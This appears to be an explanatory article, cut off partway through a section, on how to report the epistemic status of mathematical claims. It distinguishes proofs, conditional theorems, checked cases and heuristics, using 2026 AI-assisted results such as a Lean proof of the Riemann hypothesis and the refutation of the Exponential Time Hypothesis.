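# Reporting epistemic status in AI-assisted mathematics and formal verification

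## What kinds of support can a mathematical claim have?

The epistemic status of a mathematical claim is the kind of support it has and who or what has checked that support. Mathematicians have proved some statements outright, and others only on the assumption that something else is true. They believe many more because computers have tested billions of instances, or because a rough argument makes the statement likely. These kinds of claims can look similar on the page, and few readers check them. No researcher can personally verify every result that new work needs, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, so mathematicians tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust.

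AI systems produce results in bulk, without that kind of reputation behind them. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 372 results at once. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts counted 719 documents in the release (*This is normal bad work*, 2026). A reader of one of those documents needs to know which of the following kinds of support the author is offering.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
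|---|---|---|
| Informal proof | A proof in ordinary mathematical prose, which readers check | Euclid's argument that the primes never run out |
| Formal proof | A proof in a language in which a computer can check every step | Euclid's argument rewritten as computer code |
| Conditional theorem | A proved statement of the form "if this unproved assumption holds, then this follows" | A 1997 proof that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes, if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds |
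| Checked cases | Instances of a general statement that a computation has confirmed, with other instances untested | Every even number from 4 to $4\cdot 10^{18}$ is a sum of two primes |
| Exhaustive computation | A computation that covers every case a proof needs, and so forms part of the proof | A written argument handles all odd numbers above $10^{27}$, and computers handle the rest |
| Heuristic argument | Reasoning that makes a statement likely without proving it, often by treating quantities as random | A large even number splits in two in so many ways that some split should consist of two primes |
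| Conjecture | A statement that someone puts forward as true without a proof | Christian Goldbach's proposal of 1742 that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes |

A conjecture may have overwhelming evidence behind it or hardly any. The word means only that its author had no proof.

Checked cases are the easiest of these to overrate. A statement about all numbers covers infinitely many cases, so a computer that has confirmed a billion of them still has infinitely many left. The tested numbers are also not a fair sample, because they are nearly always the smallest ones. For example, let $\pi(x)$ be the number of primes up to $x$, and let $\mathrm{li}(x)$ be the smooth formula that estimates it. Jan Büthe showed by computation that $\pi(x)$ stays below $\mathrm{li}(x)$ for every $x$ from 2 to $10^{19}$. *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to $3\cdot 10^{12}$* (Platt and Trudgian, 2020)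 sets this result beside J. E. Littlewood's 1914 theorem that the difference between the two changes sign infinitely often. The claim that $\pi(x)$ is always below $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is therefore false, even though it holds throughout the range Büthe covered.

A single counterexample is enough to refute a general mathematical claim. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerned when one system of polynomial formulas can be undone by another. It had gone 87 years without a known counterexample, but that did not amount to a proof. On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Others had verified it by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning, according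 to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. Checking a counterexample of this kind takes a finite amount of algebra.

### The Riemann hypothesis before its proof

One famous statement held nearly every status in the table at some time. For numbers $s$ greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the infinite sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

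and a standard method extends it to every complex number except 1. (A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so one can picture it as a point on a plane.) The function equals zero at $-2, -4, -6$ and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. All its other zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is the statement that every one of these has real part exactly $1/2$, so that they all stand on a single vertical line, the critical line. The zeros matter because their positions control how far the count of primes can stray from its smooth estimate.

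Bernhard Riemann openly presented the Riemann hypothesis as a conjecture in 1859. He called it "sehr wahrscheinlich" (very probable), added that a rigorous proof would be desirable, and said he had set the search for one aside after a few fleeting attempts. His numerical evidence was slight. He approximated at least three zeros by hand, according to *A method for verifying the generalized Riemann hypothesis* (2024).

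Computers later extended the checking. By 1986 Jan van de Lune, Herman te Riele and Dik Winter had confirmed that the first 1.5 billion zeros lie on the critical line. In April 2020 Platt and Trudgian announced that the hypothesis holds up to height 3,000,175,332,800, where height means the imaginary part of the zero. That range contains 12,363,153,437,138 zeros. Their program counted the places on the critical line where a version of the zeta function changes sign, each of which marks a zero. A technique from Alan Turing then gave the total number of zeros in the strip up to that height. The two counts agreed, so none of those zeros lies off the line. The work took about 7.5 million core hours.

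Some computational checks are better supported than others. In 2004, Xavier Gourdon reported checking the Riemann hypothesis up to a height of about $2.44\cdot 10^{12}$, but Platt and Trudgian objected that the computation had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and that it was unclear how he had kept rounding errors from accumulating. Platt and Trudgian used interval arithmetic, in which the computer stores each number as a range certain to contain the true value. Their result is therefore a theorem about the first twelve trillion zeros, though for the full hypothesis it is only a set of checked cases.

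A check of finitely many zeta zeros only tests instances of Riemann's statement, but in another argument it can serve as an exhaustive computation. Harald Helfgott's *The ternary Goldbach conjecture is true* (2013) proves that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes. Its main argument works only for numbers from about $10^{27}$ upward. For the smaller ones, Helfgott notes, a rigorous check of the zeta zeros up to height $3.061\cdot 10^{10}$ is enough. The check guarantees that primes are never too far apart, so one can subtract a suitable prime from any of these odd numbers and get an even number that earlier tests of Goldbach's conjecture already cover.

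Other reasons to believe the hypothesis had little to do with counting. The gaps between neighbouring zeros follow the same statistics as the eigenvalues of large random matrices, and André Weil proved an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (Connes, February 2026) describes a method that starts from a handful of small primes and reproduces the first fifty zeros, the best of them to within $2.6\cdot 10^{-55}$. Connes called the numerical support for his approach overwhelming, but added that "evidence alone is not a proof." Number theorists still label the hypothesis a conjecture, and even *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis* (2022) puts it under the heading "Conjecture".

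Many of them went ahead and used it anyway, openly, as an assumption. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then

$$|\psi(x) - x| \le \frac{1}{8\pi}\sqrt{x}\,\log^2 x \qquad \text{for all } x > 59,$$

where $\psi(x)$ is a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to $x$. This is a conditional theorem. Schoenfeld's proof was complete, and what he proved was the whole "if … then" sentence. The bound by itself was something nobody could yet assert for all $x$. Büthe then showed that a partial check buys part of the conclusion: if every zero up to height $H$ is on the line, the bound holds for every $x$ above 59 with $4.92\sqrt{x/\log x} \le H$. With Platt and Trudgian's height in that formula, the bound became an unconditional theorem for $x$ up to $2.169\cdot 10^{25}$, and stayed conditional beyond.

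### Proof assistants, Lean and Mathlib

The hypothesis was finally proved in code for a proof assistant, which is software in which people, and now AI systems, write and check formal proofs. Examples are Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle, Mizar and Lean. A proof assistant checks that each line follows, by fixed rules of logic, from axioms and earlier lines, whereas the computations above try out individual instances. A finite formal proof can therefore establish a statement about infinitely many numbers, just as a written proof can.

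Lean, which is also a programming language, is the proof assistant most widely used by mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013, and a nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization, has developed it since 2023. The Lean home page shows a sample proof of Euclid's theorem that for every number $n$ there is a prime at least as large. The proof takes the smallest prime factor $p$ of $n! + 1$, where $n!$ is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to $n$. If $p$ were no larger than $n$, it would divide both $n!$ and $n! + 1$, so it would also divide 1, which is impossible for a prime. The user types commands called tactics, each of which may fill in many small steps, and after every command the screen shows what remains to be proved.

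Tactics are complicated programs, so they have faults. Lean guards against these with its kernel, the small part of the system that decides whether to accept a formal proof. Tactics must produce a complete proof object in Lean's basic logical language, and the kernel checks the whole object. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a faulty tactic can therefore waste the user's time but cannot get a bad proof accepted, so long as the kernel is sound. Anyone can also export the object and run a different checker on it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recommends using several checkers, in the hope that a bug in one would be absent from another.

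Hardly anyone working in Lean starts from the axioms. New work builds on Lean's main library, Mathlib, which holds over a million lines of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed. Mathlib includes a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis: every complex number $s$ with $\zeta(s) = 0$, other than 1 and the trivial zeros, has real part $1/2$. (The number 1 is excluded because Lean assigns functions a value even where mathematicians leave them undefined.) *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced this statement. The project also produced a formal proof of Dirichlet's theorem, which concerns the primes in arithmetic progressions (evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15). The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is also valid Lean code, but in 2025 it had no proof.

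Formalization, the translation of a statement or proof into a proof assistant's language, has usually been slow. At a 2025 workshop, participants completed a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become less frequent among larger numbers. Volunteers had already worked on the proof on weekends, and finishing it took five full days, Alex Kontorovich, one of the organizers, told the Simons Foundation. AI has changed the scale of this work. In September 2026, Anthropic used Claude to formalize Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had taken people months to verify in the 1990s, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Mathematicians had accepted the theorem for three decades, and the formalization gave it a second, stricter kind of support.

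### The proof of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, that he had found with Claude. Several independent checkers accepted the proof. One day after its release, the software's maintainers certified the statement and proof as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), establishing the conjecture as a theorem.

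Fermat's Last Theorem had an informal proof before it had a formal one, but Alpöge published a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a prose version. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and puts this one last. Mathematicians had seldom had a proof of a theorem while understanding so little about why it was true. A team at Anthropic released a version of only 76,000 lines on November 25, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since written an outline of it for human readers.

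Schoenfeld's bound now holds unconditionally for every $x$ above 59, with no change to his 1976 proof. Every other theorem that assumed only the Riemann hypothesis is now unconditional too. Alpöge's proof also covers the *generalized* Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in arithmetic progressions, so theorems that assumed that version no longer depend on an unproved hypothesis. Some theorems assume still more. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved Emil Artin's conjecture about remainders of powers by assuming the Riemann hypothesis for the zeta functions of certain number fields. Alpöge expected his method to cover these functions with more time, but the November release left Hooley's theorem conditional. Authors have often written "assuming GRH" for either assumption, so a reader now has to find out which one they meant.

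### What "solved" can mean

In August 2026, three months before the proof, Anthropic had announced another result of Claude's about the zeta function. Mathematicians could previously prove that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Enough people mistook this for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Scientific American ran an article headlined *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. The result had good support, since two of Anthropic's mathematicians had examined the argument and there was a Lean formalization. But these people were mistaken about what Claude had proved. Showing that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line is a large advance, but it still allows infinitely many exceptions.

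A reader needs to know what a mathematical claim is, what supports it, and who or what has checked that support. These can vary independently, but a single word such as "solved" or "verified" doesn't distinguish them. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that was meant to prove the same generalized hypothesis. The claim was the same, but the support was an informal proof. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people, with help from AI models, had reported problems in the draft (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The status of Alpöge's own proof also changed between November 20 and November 21, because other people had checked it, while the claim and the code stayed the same.

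Novelty is a fourth question, and a correct proof does not settle it. Kontorovich, who has edited a mathematics journal, told the Simons Foundation that journals judge separately whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean, which will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, helps only with correctness. The kernel will accept a new proof of a theorem from 1920 because it does not check whether the theorem is already known. Huiberts says an author's minimum duties include explaining which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. This requires someone who has read the literature, and checking several hundred results at once requires many such people.

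## How strong is evidence that falls short of proof?

Mathematicians rarely wait for a proof before forming an opinion about a conjecture. They use evidence that falls short of proof to choose which conjectures to work on and which to assume in the meantime. George Pólya's *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) describes this reasoning as a set of patterns, written like rules of logic. In the central pattern, a conjecture A implies a testable consequence B. If B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible.

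If a conjecture A implies B, and B turns out to be true, concluding that A is true would be a deductive fallacy, because B may be true for some other reason. Pólya claimed only that A becomes more credible. He thought it becomes much more credible if B was improbable or very unlike the consequences already verified, and only slightly more if B closely resembles them. In his other patterns, A becomes more credible when a rival conjecture fails or an analogous statement turns out to be true, and less credible when a statement that would have implied it turns out to be false. Weil's theorem about curves, for example, supported the Riemann hypothesis by analogy.

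Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, yields the central pattern and also the size of the gain. Write $P(A)$ for the degree of belief in A beforehand and $P(A \mid B)$ for the belief after learning B. Since A implies B, $P(B \mid A) = 1$, and so

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Dividing by a number below 1 makes the result larger, so belief in A rises whenever B was uncertain, and it rises more the less likely B was. The denominator has two parts:

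$$P(B) = P(A) + P(B \mid \text{not } A)\,\bigl(1 - P(A)\bigr).$$

For a given starting belief, then, how much verifying B raises the probability of A depends only on $P(B \mid \text{not } A)$, the probability that B would hold even if A were false. If someone initially gives A a 10% chance, verifying B raises the probability of A to 11% when $P(B \mid \text{not } A)$ is 90%, and to 92% when it is 1%.

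Pólya gives a historical example of the second sort. In the 1730s Leonhard Euler wanted the exact value of $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \frac1{16} + \cdots$. He treated the sine function as if it were a polynomial of infinite degree, a step he could not justify, and obtained $\pi^2/6$. He had already computed the sum numerically as 1.644934, which agrees with $\pi^2/6$ in every digit. An invalid method was unlikely to match six decimal places by luck, so Euler had good reason to trust the answer some years before he could prove it.

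### Checked cases and small numbers

Each checked case of a conjecture is also a verified consequence of it. For example, if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, then 100 is too. But the billionth case is much like the one before it, so by Pólya's rule it should add very little support.

The philosopher Alan Baker argued in *Is There a Problem of Induction for Mathematics?* (2007) that checked cases alone give no good reason to believe a general statement about numbers. Every number that anyone has tested is "minute", his term for numbers small enough to write down in ordinary notation, and almost all numbers are larger than that. The sample is therefore biased toward small numbers, and size makes a difference in arithmetic. For example, primes become rarer as numbers grow.

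Alexander Paseau's *Arithmetic, Enumerative Induction and Size Bias* (2021) separates many versions of this scepticism and raises difficulties for all of them. It is easy to state the objection so broadly that it would also count against physics. Physicists have observed only a small region of space over a short time, yet they generalize from it unless they have some reason to think the region is special.

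Bayes' rule suggests a more exact reply. Let $p$ be someone's belief that a statement is true, and let $t$ be their belief that it is false but has its first counterexample beyond the tested range. A clean check eliminates every other possibility, and belief in the statement becomes

$$\frac{p}{p+t}.$$

A person who starts from $p = 0.5$ and thinks false statements of this sort nearly always fail early might put $t$ at 0.01, and should end up 98% confident. Someone who starts from the same $p$ but puts $t$ at 0.4 should end up only 56% confident. Baker's conclusion is close to right for the second person but badly wrong for the first.

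Sometimes there is reason to expect that a conjecture, if false, would fail early. A counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would most likely be a small number, because small even numbers generally have fewer ways to be written as a sum of two primes: 100 has 6, 1,000 has 28, 10,000 has 127 and 1,000,000 has 5,402. The sample of checked cases is therefore biased towards the cases most likely to fail. Baker attributed mathematicians' confidence in the conjecture to this growth, and little of it to the number of cases checked.

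Other statements have failed very late.

| False statement | No failure up to | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pólya's conjecture (1919): among the whole numbers up to any $x \ge 2$, at least half have an odd number of prime factors | 906,150,256 | 906,150,257 |
| $\pi(x) < \mathrm{li}(x)$ for every $x \ge 2$ | $10^{19}$ | A crossing near $1.398\cdot 10^{316}$ |
| Mertens conjecture (1897): $\lvert M(x)\rvert < \sqrt{x}$ for every $x > 1$ | $10^{16}$ | Somewhere below $e^{1.59\cdot 10^{40}}$ |

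Pólya conjectured that, up to any bound of 2 or more, numbers with an even number of prime factors never outnumber those with an odd number. Repeated factors count separately, so $12 = 2\cdot 2\cdot 3$ has three. C. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture is false, and estimated that it would fail near $10^{361}$. Minoru Tanaka found the smallest counterexample in 1980, and it has only nine digits. The conjecture fails narrowly there. In the stretch just above 906 million, numbers with an even number of prime factors never lead by more than 829.

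The Mertens conjecture says that $|M(x)| < \sqrt{x}$ for all $x > 1$, where $M(x)$ is a running total over the whole numbers up to $x$. A number adds 1 to the total if it is a product of an even number of different primes, subtracts 1 if it is a product of an odd number of different primes, and adds nothing if some prime divides it twice. In 1985, Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture by showing that the ratio of $|M(x)|$ to $\sqrt{x}$ passes 1.06 for some $x$, though their proof did not produce a specific one. Between 200 and $10^{16}$, the ratio stays below 0.6, which looks like a comfortable margin.

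Littlewood's theorem helps explain why computation reveals so little about the difference between $\pi(x)$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$. On the natural scale for the problem, the swings it guarantees in this difference grow only like $\ln\ln\ln x$, which is about 1.3 at $10^{19}$ and 1.9 at $10^{316}$. Measured by this quantity, all the computing of the last century has made very little progress.

### Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence

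Heuristic arguments usually treat quantities as random, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, picked out the step they share. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, one estimates the average of their product as the product of their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

If X is 1 when one event happens and 0 otherwise, and Y is defined the same way for another event, the estimate is the product of the two events' probabilities. A reasoner should revise this default estimate if they learn that X and Y are connected. Unlike testing random samples, making the estimate requires no trials.

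Fermat's equation $a^n + b^n = c^n$ shows the method both working and failing. Take $a$, $b$ and $c$ between $N$ and $2N$. There are about $N^3$ such triples. For each one, $a^n + b^n - c^n$ is some whole number in a range whose width is roughly $N^n$. If it lands anywhere in that range with about equal chance, it equals zero with a chance of about $1/N^n$. The expected number of solutions near size $N$ is therefore

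$$N^3 \cdot \frac{1}{N^n} = N^{3-n},$$

up to a constant factor. To cover all sizes, add this up for $N = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on.

For $n = 4$ the sum is $1 + \frac12 + \frac14 + \cdots$, which is finite, and for larger $n$ it is smaller. The heuristic argument therefore predicts few solutions or none. If a search up to about 1,000 finds nothing, the rest of the sum, over all exponents from 4 up, is only about 0.002. Checked cases are strong evidence here because, according to the heuristic, any solutions are most likely to be among small numbers. Wiles's theorem confirms the prediction.

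For $n = 2$ the estimate is about $N$ solutions near size $N$. This is roughly right, since about $N/2\pi$ right-angled triangles have whole-number sides with no common factor and a hypotenuse up to $N$.

For $n = 3$ the estimate is $N^0 = 1$ at every scale. Each doubling of $N$ should add roughly as many solutions as the last, so there should be infinitely many. But Euler showed in the eighteenth century that there are none. The random model leaves out the equation's algebraic structure. Solutions correspond to points on a curve, and a rule combines known points into others, but on this curve the rule produces no new points. The presumption of independence gives the same estimate for $a^3 + b^3 = 9c^3$, yet there the rule generates infinitely many solutions from $2^3 + 1^3 = 9\cdot 1^3$.

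The same method once did better than Euler, however. He had conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. With four unknowns the expected number near size $N$ is $N^{4-4} = 1$, so again there should be solutions without end, and in 1988 Noam Elkies proved that there are. One of them is

$$2682440^4 + 15365639^4 + 18796760^4 = 20615673^4.$$

A more careful argument corrects for the connections it can identify. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near $x$ is prime with a chance of about $1/\ln x$, so pure independence gives a chance of $1/(\ln x)^2$ that $n$ and $n+2$ are both prime. But by that reasoning $n$ and $n+1$ would also both be prime endlessly often, and one of any two neighbours is even. In 1923 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published a formula that one can obtain by correcting for divisibility by each prime in turn.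 If $n$ is odd then so is $n+2$, which doubles the estimate. For an odd prime $p$, the chance that $p$ divides neither number is $1 - 2/p$, where independence would give $(1 - 1/p)^2$. Multiplying all the corrections together gives about 1.3203, and so the predicted number of twin prime pairs up to $x$ is

$$1.3203 \int_2^x \frac{dt}{(\ln t)^2}.$$

| Limit $x$ | Predicted pairs | Actual pairs |
|---|---|---|
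| $10^6$ | 8,248 | 8,169 |
| $10^8$ | 440,368 | 440,312 |
| $10^{10}$ | 27,411,417 | 27,412,679 |

At $10^{10}$ the prediction is off by about one part in 22,000. Without the corrections it would have been about 20.8 million, too low by nearly a quarter. Such close agreement is much better evidence than a long list of twin primes, because a wrong formula would be very unlikely to produce it. Euler's six decimals were good evidence for the same reason.

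Heuristic arguments also correctly predict the three late failures. If the plus and minus ones in $M(x)$ behaved like coin tosses, the total would exceed $\sqrt{x}$ infinitely often. A coin-tossing version of Pólya's count would keep changing sign, as would the gap between $\pi(x)$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ if the primes were random. Someone who trusted these random models over the data would have been right all three times, but wrong about the cubic Fermat equation. Christiano and colleagues' main open problem is whether a general procedure could accept sound uses of the presumption of independence without also accepting spurious ones. They described one simple candidate and found it inadequate.

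### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists have relied on unproved statements even more heavily than number theorists. Their best-known assumption is P ≠ NP, which is still open. It means that there are problems a computer can't solve quickly even though it can check their solutions quickly. A central example is 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. Each condition has three entries, such as "x or y or not z". Trying every choice takes about $2^n$ steps. Over several decades researchers reduced this to about $1.31^n$, which is still exponential.

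In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that there is some constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least about $2^{cn}$ steps. A stronger version, SETH, states that as the conditions in the formula get longer, the best possible running time approaches the $2^n$ of plain search.

Specialists knew that the evidence for ETH was thin. About two years before ETH was refuted, Bill Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing it. He published them after the refutation in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Lance Fortnow. Many people had tried to find a faster algorithm and failed, which he said was "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". His only other reason was his own opinion. He had a better argument for P ≠ NP, because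 a fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, but he knew of nothing comparable for ETH. Fortnow had conceded on the blog in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that "we can't be completely confident" in SETH and similar assumptions, but he did not expect anyone to disprove them soon.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted ETH. Its algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps that is, apart from a polynomial factor,

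$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

An algorithm refutes ETH if its exponent falls below $cn$ for every fixed positive $c$ once $n$ is large enough. This exponent does, because $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero. The same algorithm works for conditions of any fixed length, so SETH is false too. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), dated the next day, presented a second refutation, which an internal Claude model had discovered.

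Both came with formal proofs in Lean. Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's formal proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result for that weaker bound, which is still enough to refute ETH. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof they describe as elementary and self-contained. They used ChatGPT extensively but credited the main ideas to themselves.

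By Bayes' rule, the failed attempts to find a faster algorithm were only weak evidence for ETH. They were certain to fail if ETH was true, but they were also quite likely to fail if ETH was false and the algorithm was merely hard to find. The short proof by Mazor and Pass suggests that earlier attempts failed partly because of where people had looked, although Mazor and Pass had the advantage of knowing that ETH was false.

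Experiments would not have helped. With logarithms to base 2 and constant factors ignored, $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ falls to 1/2 only when $n$ reaches $2^{256}$, about $10^{77}$. From the parameters in OpenAI's paper, Szeider calculated that even the better of its two algorithms does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could hold an input large enough for it to do anything else. Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm would ever beat the method that practical SAT solvers already use.

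Two similar assumptions were refuted along with ETH. The 3SUM problem asks whether three of $n$ given integers add up to zero, and many researchers believed that no algorithm could improve on $n^2$ steps by a fixed power of $n$. Anthropic found one that takes about $n^{1.9992}$. The corresponding belief about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network was that no algorithm could improve on $n^3$ steps in the same way. It was refuted by an algorithm that takes about $n^{2.9995}$ steps when the distances are whole numbers. A fourth assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true, and Gasarch counted himself right on one of the four. These four prominent cases are far from a fair sample, but they do not support treating expert consensus about hardness as nearly certain.

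### What happened to the theorems that assumed it

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate that hundreds, if not thousands, of published results rested on ETH. Most of them come from reductions. An author shows how to turn any 3-SAT formula into, say, a network of similar size, so that solving a problem about the network also solves the formula. If ETH holds, the network problem must also take exponential time.

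These theorems are conditional, so the refutation did not make any of them false. But because their assumption is false, we can no longer use them to conclude how long the problems take to solve.

Some of the conclusions are now known to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Independent Set and Vertex Cover among the problems that gain subexponential algorithms. Independent Set asks for a large group of points in a network with no links between them, and Vertex Cover asks for a small group of points that touches every link. The paper also explains why other problems do not obviously gain. If the chosen points must form a connected group, the natural translation into a formula uses about $n \log n$ variables instead of $n$, and the extra factor more than cancels the saving. Fortnow noted that Subset Sum and the Traveling Salesman problem gain nothing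 new for a similar reason. Their best algorithms still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ and $2^n$ steps.

Many other conclusions still hold, almost unchanged, under a weaker assumption. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which states that no algorithm decides formulas of length $L$ in $O(2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}})$ steps, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because their exponent, though smaller than any fixed fraction of $n$, is still greater for large $n$ than any fixed power of $n$ below 1, such as $n^{0.99}$. Brunner and colleagues proved that the old reductions still give lower bounds under SH. If a reduction turns a formula of size $s$ into an instance of size about $s^b$, then SH rules out every running time of the form $2^{O(L^{1/b - \varepsilon})}$ for the new problem, where $L$ is the length of the instance.

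| Problem | Excluded if ETH held | Excluded if SH holds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Set, $n$ points | $2^{o(n)}$ | $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$ |
| A round trip through all $n$ points of a planar network | $2^{o(\sqrt n)}$ | $2^{O(n^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$ |
| $k \times k$ Clique: in a $k \times k$ grid of points, one from each row, all linked to each other | $2^{o(k\log k)}$ | $2^{O(k^{1-\varepsilon})}$ |

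As the last row shows, SH cannot distinguish $k$ from $k\log k$ in an exponent, whereas ETH could. Szeider has proposed taking the old bound for $k\times k$ Clique as a hypothesis, from which several other bounds follow. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]*, recovers many of the finer bounds by assuming only that no algorithm finds $k$ mutually linked points among $n$ in time $F(k)\,n^c$, where $F$ is a computable function and $c$ is the same for every $k$. His versions carry a technical computability condition, but several otherwise match the old exponents.

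Some questions are open again. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) concerns the shortest network joining a given set of points. Its bounds would have matched the known algorithms under Gap-ETH, a stronger assumption than ETH, but are only nearly tight under the assumption that remains. The paper adds that computer scientists may reasonably disagree about whether to believe that assumption. The evidence for it is, after all, much the same as the evidence for ETH. Gasarch suggested conjecturing that 3SUM cannot be solved in fewer than about $n^{1.5}$ steps, "at least until AI gives an $O(n^{1.499999})$ algorithm". A bound that needs no assumption would be safer, but *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that such bounds for general computers are far beyond current techniques.

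The damage was limited because authors had stated the assumption in their theorems, as is customary. Readers could tell which results to revisit, and Brunner and colleagues could reuse the reductions, whose proofs were still correct. If the papers had stated unconditionally that their problems take exponential time, some of their theorems would now be false, and someone would have to find out which.

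The label helps only readers who see it. In 2016 Fortnow was replying to Moshe Vardi's complaint that the press oversold theoretical results. One example was the claim that nobody could improve the standard method for computing edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, when the theorem behind the claim assumed SETH. After the refutation, WIRED made the opposite mistake in a headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

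### Probabilities for unproved statements

The calculations with Bayes' rule above ignore the fact that standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0. ETH was already false in 1999, so a reasoner who fully obeyed the theory would have given it probability 0 from the start. The theory doesn't allow for someone who understands the question, has not yet found the answer and thinks 80% is about right.

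*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved. It treats these probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a statement is worth \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The reasoner sets a price for every share each day, while a slow process keeps proving theorems. The prices meet the standard if no trading strategy that a computer can run in polynomial time, and that risks only a limited amount of money, can make unlimited profits from them.

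Suppose the reasoner kept pricing statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7" at 30%, for digits too remote to compute in time. If a tenth of those digits are sevens, a trader could keep selling these shares and grow rich as the answers came in. The reasoner therefore has to move its prices towards 10%, unless a fast strategy could exploit some pattern in the digits, and so it learns from checked cases without a proof. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that such a reasoner outpaces its theorem-proving process by settling on good prices for provable statements before the proofs arrive.

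Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the standard, but its guarantees concern the long run. They allow any finite number of bad probabilities along the way, and they do not determine what probability a particular conjecture should have today.

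## How did mathematicians label such evidence before AI?

Computer scientists who relied on ETH named it in their theorems. Mathematicians had no equally clear custom for labeling a paper whose proof was incomplete. By the early 1990s, such papers included some of the most exciting work in geometry. Theoretical physicists, above all Edward Witten, were making discoveries about knots and curved spaces without proving them, and some mathematicians had begun to work the same way.

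Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist, and Frank Quinn, a topologist, wanted rules for labeling such evidence. The title of their paper *Theoretical mathematics* (1993) comes from physics, where theorists speculate and experimenters test. They argued that proof does the job of experiment in mathematics. They accepted speculation and praised conjectures that had been openly conjectural from the start, but they worried about authors presenting speculation as theorems.

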